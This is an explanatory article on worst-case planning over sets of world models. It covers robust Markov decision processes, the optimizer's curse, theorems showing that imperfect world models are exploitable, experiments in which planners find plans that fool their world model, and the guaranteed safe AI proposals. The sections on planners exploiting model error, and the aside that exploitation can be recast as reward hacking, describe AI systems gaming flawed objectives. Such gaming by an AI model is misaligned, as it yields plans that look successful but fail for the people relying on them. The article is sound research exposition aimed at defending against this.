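# Worst-case planning over sets of world models as a defense against exploiting model error

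## Planners, world models and the worst-case rule

Worst-case planning over a set of world models is a way of choosing actions when knowledge of the world is imperfect. An ordinary planner uses one world model, a mathematical description of how the world responds to actions, and searches for the course of action that scores best in it. Where the model is wrong, the search tends to favor actions that look good because of the errors, which researchers call model exploitation. A worst-case planner uses many models. It scores each course of action by the lowest result that any of them predicts, and chooses the one with the highest score.

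The mathematics comes largely from research on robust Markov decision processes, a field that has been active since the mid-2000s (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). Some proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on closely related reasoning.

### Markov decision processes

The usual setting for planning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each transition gives a reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

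A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random and possibly with an eye to everything that has happened so far. Its value is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

R(π, P) = expected sum over t of γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here π is the policy and γ is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

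Grand-Clément gives a small example in which an agent leaves a base, lands in either a good place or a bad one, returns to base and starts again. Leaving the good place earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The first of two actions leads to the good place with probability p, the second with probability 1 − p. If q is the overall chance that a policy reaches the good place on each trip, the policy's value from the base is γq/(1 − γ²). With p = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, always taking the first action has a value of 3.32, and always taking the second has a value of 1.42.

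A planner is a procedure that takes such a process and returns a good policy. Most planners lean on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of its successors:

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)], summing over s′

Grand-Clément proves that this equation has exactly one solution when there are finitely many states and actions, and that taking a maximizing action in every state is then optimal from any starting point. The solution can be found by starting with zero for every state and applying the right-hand side repeatedly; each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. The procedure takes the transition table as an input and doesn't test it against the world, so the resulting policy is optimal for that table, whether or not the table is accurate.

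In practice nobody has the true table, so the planner uses a world model instead. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow and a wide sense of the term. In model-based reinforcement learning, it means a learned transition function together with a predictor of rewards. Elsewhere it covers almost any general-purpose simulator that can support planning or answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. The narrow sense is enough for the mathematics. With the rewards held fixed, a world model is one candidate for P. The nominal model is the best-estimate candidate, the one an ordinary planner would use.

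### Randomness and ignorance

The 0.7 in the example describes randomness in the world. An agent that knows this number still can't tell where the next trip will end, but it has nothing more to learn about the odds. Not knowing p is ignorance about the world, which more data can reduce without changing the randomness.

Suppose the agent knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.9. A planner that assumes the midpoint, 0.65, always takes the first action and expects a value of 3.08. If p is actually 0.4, the value is 1.89. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin has a value of 2.37 for every p. No policy can guarantee more than that, even if it learns as it acts, because p = 0.5 is possible and every policy has a value of exactly 2.37 there.

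Ignorance also compounds over time. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) describes a robot whose moves each succeed with a probability known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.9. Over two moves, setting each probability to one end of the range gives four extreme cases, and the chance that both moves succeed runs from 0.36 to 0.81. A planner could calculate with any single figure in that range, but doing so would hide how little anyone knows about the robot.

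Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which no probabilities are attached. A Bayesian would instead give each candidate model a weight, update the weights on the data to get a posterior, and plan for the weighted average. On many problems this agrees with worst-case planning, but the two differ when a model with a small weight predicts something terrible.

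### The rule and its guarantee

Call the set of models under consideration the uncertainty set, U. The worst-case or maximin rule chooses the policy that attains

max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ]

One can picture the worst-case rule as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an opponent who has seen it picks the model in U under which that policy performs worst. Grand-Clément uses this game to build intuition for the whole subject. The opponent is a device for calculating the worst case, so using the rule does not require believing that the world is hostile.

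What the planner gets in return is a guarantee with a one-line proof. Let π* be the chosen policy, v* its worst-case value over U, and P₀ the true world. If P₀ is in U, then

R(π*, P₀) ≥ min over P in U of R(π*, P) = v*

because a minimum over a set is never larger than any member of it. The realized expected value is at least the promised one. The proof doesn't care how the models came about, how many there are or how hard the planner searched. That last point is the attraction: a stronger search over policies can only raise v*, and the promise still holds.

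The condition can be slightly weaker, since U only needs to contain some model under which the value of π* is no higher than its true value. Both versions of the condition are called coverage. Without coverage, the inequality is not guaranteed to hold.

Three models and three options show how the rule differs from its rivals. The weights are the planner's posterior probabilities.

| Option | Model 1 (weight 0.6) | Model 2 (weight 0.3) | Model 3 (weight 0.1) | Weighted average | Worst case |
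|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Action B | 9 | 8 | −20 | 5.8 | −20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A nominal planner uses Model 1 alone and picks B, expecting 9. B also has the higher Bayesian average, 5.8 to 5. The worst-case planner picks A. Unlike in the coin example, randomizing doesn't help here, because choosing B with probability q lowers the value in Model 3 to 5 − 25q.

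By the planner's own weights, choosing A gives up 0.8 on average, much like an insurance premium. The choice leaves the planner 4 worse off if Model 1 is true and 25 better off if Model 3 is true. Philosophers and decision theorists dispute whether it is rational to accept the average loss for this protection.

The Bayesian planner switches to A if the weight of Model 3 rises above roughly 13 percent, with the other two weights kept in proportion. The worst-case planner ignores the weights, so it rejects B whether Model 3 has a weight of one in a thousand or one in ten. If Model 3 is removed from U, B's worst case rises to 8 and the worst-case planner picks B. Its choice therefore depends on whether the person who defined U included Model 3.

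The guarantee is also easy to overrate. It bounds an average over many runs, so a single run can come out far below v*. It doesn't ensure that π* is the best policy in the true world, and in Model 1 it isn't. The guaranteed value may also be too low to be useful. If a fourth model gave −100 for every option, including inaction, the guaranteed value would be only −100. The guarantee would still hold, but it would give no reason to prefer A to B, since all three options would have the same worst case.

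### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is the best-known attempt to build AI safety on this kind of reasoning. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) define and defend this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that current practice relies on testing, which can find failures but can't rule them out. They want an AI system to come with a quantitative guarantee about its effects on the world, and they build the guarantee from three parts.

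- The world model describes how the system's outputs affect what happens outside it. It need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect that bears on safety, and where possible err on the side of predicting too many.
- The safety specification is the formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Unlike an open-ended reward it has a ceiling, so a system can satisfy it fully and has nothing to gain by pushing further.
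- The verifier checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure that others can audit.

One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and the system checks whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a conservative bound.

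A formal appendix states the proposal in a form close to the maximin rule. Its world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next. In the ordinary case, such as a Markov decision process, the set has one member. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

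If a policy's value in a model is defined as one minus the probability of harm, then a safety check that requires this probability to stay below a limit p in every model is the same as requiring a worst-case value above 1 − p. If any policy passes the check, the maximin policy does too. But the check leaves designers more freedom than the maximin rule, because they can choose the most useful policy that passes rather than the most cautious one.

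Dalrymple and colleagues allow for distributions over models as well as sets, and much of their discussion of learned world models is Bayesian. Sets are useful for parts of the world that are hard to model probabilistically, most obviously human behavior. They note that an accurate and readable probabilistic model of human behavior would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest instead defining a class of things each person might do, without assigning probabilities to them, and having the verifier check the specification against every one.

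It is also unclear where the probabilities would come from. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model will then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. This bound falls quickly: if ε is one in a thousand, it is about 37 percent after a thousand steps. It also requires a trustworthy figure for ε, which is hard to get in an unfamiliar situation.

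A related programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) uses the term "Knightian". The call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) states that probability alone "lacks sufficient epistemological humility" and that correctness should mean that the probability of harm stays within a limit for all models in a class. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) asks for a single framework for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. A sample specification in the thesis allows at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of Dalrymple's ideas by other writers, adds a practical reason for using a collection of models, which is that the sciences contain competing theories and it is hard to be sure that the right one is included.

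At the other extreme, a planner that ignored probabilities and had to survive every physically possible accident would find no acceptable policy, because almost anything is *possible*. A commenter on davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of the plan that Dalrymple posted under that online name, describes a compromise in which humans build a set of models that "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". This would keep enough probability for a sensible policy to ignore freak motions of molecules, and enough worst-case reasoning that, for any harmful scheme, at least one model in the set would predict the harm. The commenter adds that much of the work lies in striking this balance, and that if it can be done, a toy example should show it.

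The idea has had mixed success as a research programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees but notes that they remain hard to build. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had advanced faster than expected, so funding specialized systems for the job had become less worthwhile. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 moves £18 million from those systems to tools for modeling and verification. Ammann also sees less chance than before of timely international agreement on gatekeepers, the verified checks that powerful AI would have had to pass. The thesis still includes the request for a framework with both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

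## How a planner ends up exploiting the errors of its model

A planner carries out the plan that its world model scores highest, and a plan is more likely to score highest if the model has overestimated it. The model can therefore mislead the planner even if its errors cancel out across all the plans it could score.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. It shows that the chosen project will, on average, be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

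Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, according to calculations by Smith and Winkler reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019). The highest of 10 averages 1.54. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 options and 4.9 for a million. The average grows this slowly only because large errors are so rare in a normal distribution. If a model is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, the highest estimate will be much further above the true value.

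The general proof is short. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the one that is truly best. Then

estimate(i) − true(i) ≥ estimate(i) − true(j) ≥ estimate(j) − true(j)

The first step holds because j is truly best, and the second holds because i has the highest estimate. The last difference averages 0, so the first difference averages at least 0.

The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1 instead of all equal, the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. (Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) traced the original paper's figure of 0.22 to a faulty simulation.) Errors shared by all plans also do less damage than errors specific to particular plans, because shared errors don't distort the choice. For example, a model that underestimates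 every route's travel time by ten minutes still ranks the routes correctly.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a sharper version for planners in *SAFER*, a study of simulated self-driving cars. If the model is unbiased for each candidate plan, then on average the planner overestimates the value of its chosen plan by at least as much as it loses by not choosing the best one. They also show that this loss is at most the model's error on the chosen plan minus its error on the best plan. A model can therefore be badly wrong about most plans without causing any loss, as long as it is accurate about those two, but nobody knows in advance which two they are.

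The curse also makes ordinary safety margins unreliable. Suppose 100 options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent standard normal errors. Subtracting 1.645 from each estimate gives a lower bound that is correct 95 percent of the time for any single option, but for the option with the highest estimate it is wrong 99.4 percent of the time. Covering all 100 options at once with 95 percent confidence requires a margin of about 3.3. The guarantee of worst-case planning therefore depends on coverage for whichever policy the search selects, not just for a typical one.

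Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which treats each estimate as a noisy measurement and combines it with a prior belief about what such options are usually worth. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option with an estimate of 4 and a standard error of 2 then has a posterior mean of 0.8, while an option with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 0.5 has a posterior mean of 1.6. The second option ranks higher because its estimate is more reliable. If the probabilities are correct, this method removes the expected disappointment entirely, but Ben-Haim questions where those probabilities would come from.

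The alternative in Ben-Haim's notes is related to worst-case planning. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be furthest off, relative to its usual error, before the value drops below that minimum. If the minimum is 1, the reliable option wins again, because it can withstand an error twice its usual size, while its rival can withstand one only one and a half times its usual size. If the minimum is 1.5, the rival wins. This method needs no prior, but someone still has to choose the minimum.

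### Why some comparisons come out backwards

The curse is about how far estimates miss. A planner can live with large misses if the model still puts policies in the right order, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by the failure of that order. Let P₀ be the true world and P̂ the model. The pair is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

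R(π, P₀) > R(π′, P₀) and R(π′, P̂) > R(π, P̂)

In words, π is really better, but the model prefers π′.

A model can be wrong without being exploitable in this sense. In the earlier example of an agent that leaves its base and returns, the first action reaches the good place with probability p. If the planner's model sets p to 0.65 when the true probability is 0.7, the planner gets every value wrong, but it still ranks all fixed mixtures of the two actions correctly, because choosing the first action more often is better at either probability. If the true probability is instead 0.4, the planner's ranking is reversed.

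The main theorem shows that harmless disagreement of this kind is a special case. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an "open subset", meaning at least one policy that randomizes over all its actions, together with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. On such a set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This rules out a simplified model that misses some differences between policies but never gets one backwards, which designers might reasonably have hoped for. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies or to almost deterministic ones doesn't help.

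Comparing gradients shows why a model can rank two policies in the wrong order. A gradient lists how quickly a policy's value changes as each of its action probabilities goes up. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. In the true world, raising the first one helps and raising the second makes no difference, so the gradient is (1, 0). In the model, raising either helps equally, so the gradient is (1, 1). If we raise the first probability by a small amount d and lower the second by 2d, the true value rises by d but the predicted value falls by d. A step of the same size in the opposite direction lowers the true value and raises the predicted one, so the model ranks the two resulting policies in the wrong order.

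Such a direction exists wherever the two gradients don't point exactly the same way. If the gradients point the same way throughout some small region, the models must agree about all policies, because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and two such functions match everywhere if they match in one region.

A planner that chooses from a finite list of policies escapes the theorem, but it gets no assurance in exchange. For *reward functions*, Joar Skalse and colleagues had shown in 2022 that a finite list always allows an imperfect substitute that never reverses a comparison, apart from some degenerate cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample for world models. It has two states and three policies: one earns a reward of 1 at every step, one earns nothing, and the third always ends up somewhere in between. Every possible model ranks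 these three alike, so no imperfect but safe substitute exists to be found. Nothing in the example is exploitable either. It shows that the guarantee for reward functions doesn't carry over, not that finite lists are always dangerous, and which lists are safe remains an open question. (Any case of exploitation can also be rewritten as reward hacking, where the flaw lies in the reward.)

The theorem proves only that a reversal exists somewhere between a pair of models. The reversal could be tiny, and the planner might never have to choose between the two policies involved, so the theorem is of little help in judging how serious the problem is.

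### How far ahead a planner can safely look

To separate trivial reversals from serious ones, the same paper sets a tolerance, ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies and each model sees a gap of more than ε between them. With rewards between 0 and 1, the paper derives a "safe horizon":

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

Here δ is the most that the models can differ, for any state and action, on the probability of any set of next states. The planner's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps when the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the effective horizon is no longer than H, no reversal larger than ε is possible on any set of policies.

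For ε = 1, the full reward for one step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A one-step error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold.

Greater accuracy extends the horizon so little partly because ε stays fixed while the total reward at stake grows. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10 percent of the maximum possible value, the same bound allows horizons of about 12 and 1,112, so the horizon grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy.

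A two-state example shows that the bound is tight. The agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a second state, where it earns nothing and which it can't leave. One action is safe and the other causes a fall with probability δ, but the model has them swapped, so the planner always takes the dangerous action. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, its true value is about 50 out of a possible 100. An error of one percentage point halves the planner's value because the agent faces the same risk at every step.

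The formula is less useful for judging a learned model, because δ is a maximum over all states and actions. A model may be very accurate on its training data and very inaccurate for some states and actions missing from that data. In the extreme case, δ = 1, the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only 2. We can't tell from a model's average prediction error how close its δ is to 1.

### Longer searches, worse plans

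*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tests whether real planners find such errors in three publicly released world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. These latent world models turn camera images into lists of numbers and predict how the numbers will change. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the numbers for an image of the goal.

Most of the tests used the cross-entropy method (CEM). In its standard setting, it runs for 30 rounds, in each of which it samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and centers the next round's samples on those. The other planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), is a similar sampling method. Tian and colleagues used a simulator to carry out the plan that the search had reached after each round.

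On a task called Wall, where an agent has to get through a door into another room, CEM with DINO-WM did best after 11 rounds, solving 56 percent of the problems. It solved 39 percent after 30 rounds and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted cost fell throughout. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't, by analogy with images altered to fool a classifier.

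The damage was measured as the share of problems that a planner solved at some point in its search but no longer solved at the end. That share was between 14 and 68 percent in seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and 8 percent or less in the other six. The last column of the table gives results with a consistency check added to the planner.

| Task | World model | Planner | Solved, then lost | Final success | Final success with check |
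|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
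| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Four of the seven bad cases come from Wall, and a bug in its released training data explains them. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving one. DINO-WM learned both, and CEM exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and retrained the model, the share of lost problems fell from 52 to 5 percent. So the most dramatic figures partly reflect this bug. The usual test had missed it because the model's error on held-out data looked normal. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't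 show that a model is safe to use.

No one identified such a bug in Cube, in which a robot arm moves a block. The failed plans there mostly combined actions of ordinary size in ways that the model mispredicted, so limiting the size of actions did not change the share of lost problems.

A plan's forecast is almost no help in predicting whether the plan will fail. Given one plan that failed and one that succeeded, the predicted cost identified the failure 51 percent of the time on Wall and 55 percent on Cube, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Standard measures of how unusual a forecast looks did little better, at 63 percent or less. This makes sense, since the search selected each plan because its forecast looked successful.

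A driving experiment provides weaker evidence from a more realistic setting. Qu and colleagues trained a world model in the CARLA driving simulator, along with a driver that copied an expert. The copying driver ran 1.3 red lights per 100 kilometers. A planner that used the world model to search for better maneuvers ran 5.7, though it completed slightly more of each route. These figures don't establish that the planner exploited errors in its model, because it might just have given traffic lights lower priority.

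With a penalty for predicted collisions, the planner ran 4.3 red lights per 100 kilometers. Qu and colleagues later used a million steps of the planner's own driving to retrain only the part of the model that predicts what happens next, without changing the parts that score the outcomes. The rate fell to 1.0. Because the scoring was the same, faulty predictions probably caused most of the violations. Collisions with pedestrians didn't fall, however, until the researchers retrained the scoring as well.

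### Reading the actions back from the forecast

A plan, unlike an image, comes with a list of actions, and Tian and colleagues use these actions to check the predicted states. They train a small second network on real data to infer the action that led from one state to the next. During planning, this network infers actions from the predicted states. If these differ from the actions in the plan, the planner adds a penalty to the plan's cost. They call this a round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

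The models predict one new state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same place. On the TwoRoom task, the second network could infer the sum of the five actions almost perfectly, but it was no better at inferring the individual actions than always guessing the average. The check therefore compares only the sums. For CEM on Wall, this gave a success rate of 0.76, against 0.64 for a version that compared individual actions and 0.61 for a penalty on disagreement among several models.

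The check only has to penalize bad plans more than good ones, by enough to reverse the model's mistaken ranking, so it can work without identifying bad plans reliably. It raised success in all seven of the bad cases, with statistically significant gains in five, and added at most 3.1 percent to planning time. In the other six cases it produced no significant gain, and several scores fell.

The check also helps less when the agent can stop and replan. On Wall, the standard replanning procedure ends each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate, and the check raised success only from 0.88 to 0.89. On Cube, where replanning alone succeeded less often, the check raised success from 0.70 to 0.81.

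The second network is also a learned model, so the search can find its errors too. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65, still far above the 0.28 that CEM achieved alone. The same doubling did little harm on Cube or TwoRoom, but the drop on Wall suggests that a stronger search can make the check less effective. The worst-case guarantee, by contrast, holds however hard the planner searches, provided that the set of models has coverage.

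## Robust Markov decision processes: computing the worst-case plan

The maximin rule defines the best policy but doesn't give a way to find it. A problem with 100 states and 10 actions has 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and an uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many models to score each one against. A robust Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with an uncertainty set in place of a single table of transition probabilities. A planner can find the maximin policy almost as easily as an ordinary optimal policy for some kinds of uncertainty set, but no fast method is known for others.

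### The robust Bellman equation

The easy cases rely on rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary can choose the worst case separately for each state, or for each state and action. In the simplest version, every pair of a state s and an action a has its own set U(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state, and any combination of choices from these sets counts as a model in U. Such a set is (s, a)-rectangular. (A rectangle is likewise every combination of a point from one interval and a point from another.) The ordinary Bellman equation then needs only one change, a minimum inside the maximum:

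v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)) ], summing over s′

Satia and Lave studied sets of this kind in 1973, but the modern theory comes from Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). They showed that some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. They also gave fast ways to compute the inner minimum for several shapes of U(s, a).

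In one common type of uncertainty set, the adversary starts from the nominal distribution and can move a limited amount of probability between next states. The inner minimum is then simple to compute by moving that much probability from the best next states to the worst one.

Suppose a delivery robot is either working or broken, and a broken robot earns nothing and never recovers. A working robot can drive fast for a reward of 10 per trip or carefully for a reward of 8. The nominal model puts the chance of breaking at 0.05 for a fast trip and 0.04 for a careful one. The robot has rarely driven fast, so the adversary may raise the chance of breaking by up to 0.25 for a fast trip but only 0.01 for a careful one. In the worst case, the chance of breaking is therefore 0.30 for a fast trip and 0.05 for a careful one.

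Robust value iteration solves the new equation in the same way as the ordinary one, by repeated passes that start from zero. With γ = 0.9, the first pass sees only the immediate rewards, so fast driving wins and a working robot gets a value of 10. The second pass gives

- fast: 10 + 0.9 · (0.70 · 10 + 0.30 · 0) = 16.30
- careful: 8 + 0.9 · (0.95 · 10 + 0.05 · 0) = 16.55

and the choice switches to careful driving, where it stays.

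| Pass | Fast, worst case | Careful, worst case | New value of a working robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 16.30 | 16.55 | 16.55 |
| 3 | 20.43 | 22.15 | 22.15 |
| Limit | 44.76 | 55.17 | 55.17 |

An ordinary planner using the nominal model always drives fast. This plan has an expected value of 69.0 under that model, but only 27.0 if the true chance of breaking is 0.30. Careful driving guarantees 55.2 and is worth 58.8 if the nominal model is right. The robust planner gives up about 10 under the nominal model to gain about 28 in the worst case.

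The errors shrink at least as fast as the ordinary method guarantees. If the first pass changes the values by at most 10, a bound in Grand-Clément's notes guarantees that every value is within 0.01 of the truth after 93 passes when γ is 0.9, and after 1,152 passes when γ is 0.99. If every value is within ε of the truth, the resulting policy's guarantee can still fall short of the best one by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 18ε when γ is 0.9.

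### Planning from the adversary's side

Finding the worst model for a fixed policy is an ordinary planning problem with the adversary as the planner. The states are the same, the adversary's action in each state is to choose transition probabilities from the set, and its reward is the negative of the original reward. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose independently in each state, as an ordinary policy can, so the standard algorithms work for both the original planner and the adversary.

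The planner commits first in the worst-case game, but Grand-Clément proves that for (s, a)-rectangular sets it could guarantee no more if the adversary had to commit first. So there is a policy π* and a model P* that are best replies to each other. In the robot example, P* has breaking probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, and careful driving is the ordinary optimal policy for that model.

A robust planner therefore behaves like an ordinary planner with one particular pessimistic model. Nobody can write that model down in advance, because which next state is worst depends on the values, which the same calculation produces.

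### Wrong in every state at once

A rectangular set can let the adversary make choices that couldn't occur in the real world. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, the only unknown is p, the chance of rain. An agent starts the day in one of two towns, each with probability one half, and only that day's earnings count. In the first town it runs a stall that earns 1 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one. In the second it can either do nothing or sell umbrellas, which earns 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. The agent knows only that p is the same in both towns and lies between 0 and 1.

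If the agent sells umbrellas half of the time when it finds itself in the second town, its average earnings are

½ · (1 − p) + ½ · ½ · (2p − 1) = ¼

for every p, because the umbrellas hedge the stall. A rectangular set allows a separate p for each town. The adversary then makes rain certain where the agent has a stall and impossible where it could sell umbrellas. The best guarantee falls from ¼ to 0, and the planner stops selling umbrellas, although no single value of p could cause both losses.

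The same thing can happen between actions. In the earlier example of the agent at its base, choosing between the two actions with a fair coin guaranteed a value of 2.37, because any p that hurts one action helps the other. An (s, a)-rectangular set lets the adversary use p = 0.4 against the first action and p = 0.9 against the second. The coin toss then no longer protects the agent, whose best guarantee is 1.89, from always taking the first action.

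However, the shared p can lead to inconsistent plans, which rectangular sets avoid. If the agent knows that it will start in the second town, its best worst-case plan is to do nothing there, since selling umbrellas half of the time could lose ½ on average. An agent that planned before learning its starting point would therefore want to change its plan on arrival.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses geometry to examine how pessimistic rectangular sets are. If a model has n errors and each can be as large as 1, the possible combinations form a cube, which is a rectangular set. If the errors share one overall limit, so that their squares sum to at most 1, the combinations form a ball inside the cube. The ball fills 79 percent of a square, 52 percent of an ordinary cube and 0.25 percent of a ten-dimensional one.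 Kumar and colleagues show that this share shrinks exponentially with the number of states, and conclude that a rectangular set consists mostly of unlikely models in which nearly everything goes wrong together.

Comparing volumes exaggerates how much worse the cube is than the ball for a planner, whose loss depends only on how far the value can fall. If each error lowers the value at the same rate, the worst corner of the cube lowers it √n times as much as the worst point of the ball, or ten times as much for 100 errors. The argument also holds only if large errors rarely coincide. That is a reasonable assumption when each error comes from a separate small sample, but a common cause, such as the mislabeled positions in the Wall training data, can make the predictions wrong in many states at once.

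### When the best policy has to learn

When a rectangular set of models is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, a planner can consider only stationary policies without lowering the worst-case return it can achieve. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities every time the agent reaches a given state. For other sets, the best policy may have to depend on what has happened so far.

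Suppose the agent at the base knows that p is either 0 or 1. The best stationary policy still tosses a coin on every trip, for a guaranteed value of 2.37. A policy with a memory can toss the coin once, see where it ends up, and then reach the good place on every later trip. Its guaranteed value is

γ · [½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)] = 4.29

The transitions are unknown in only one state, so this set is rectangular by state, but it isn't convex. Making it convex would add p = 0.5 and bring the guarantee back down to 2.37.

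Learning can also help when the set is convex but not rectangular. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and the next state is state 1 with the same unknown probability p, regardless of the current state or the agent's action. At every step the agent bets on whether the state will change. A bet on no change scores 0 if right and −1 if wrong, while a bet on a change scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The best stationary policy bets on no change two-thirds of the time. It loses an average of a third of a point per step for every p, a discounted total of 3.33 when γ is 0.9. A better policy does the same for two steps, then always bets that the next state will be the one it saw after its first step. Its worst-case loss is 2.66.

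Policies with memory are much harder to search over, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. A policy that stops learning after some number of steps can come arbitrarily close to the best guarantee, but a closer approximation requires learning for more steps.

### Why general sets are hard

For a general set of models, even scoring a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and colleagues that starts from one of these problems, deciding whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle. Such a cycle is a route along the network's links that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start.

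The proof turns each of the network's n nodes into a state. The agent has only one action and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in the starting state. The adversary picks the transition probabilities under two restrictions. The agent can only move along links, and the probabilities of entering each state, summed over all the states the agent could come from, must equal 1.

The adversary keeps the agent's earnings low by delaying its return to the starting state for as long as possible. Under the second restriction, the agent takes at most n steps to return, on average. Irregular returns give the agent a higher value than regular ones with the same average, because an early return gains more from discounting than an equally late one loses. The agent's value is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this bound only if the agent returns exactly every n steps, which requires a Hamiltonian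 cycle. With four states and γ = 0.9, the lowest possible value is 2.91. If the links form only two separate loops of two states each, the value is 5.26. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists.

The restriction on entering each state links the states. Without it, the set would be rectangular and the worst case easy to compute, but the answer would not show whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists, because the adversary could sometimes trap the agent in a loop that never returns to the start.

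A planner can always replace a coupled set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The larger set still has coverage if the original did, so the guarantee remains valid, but it may be much lower than necessary. Grand-Clément also proves that if a convex set isn't rectangular by state, the robust Bellman equation gives the wrong value for that set for some choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor.

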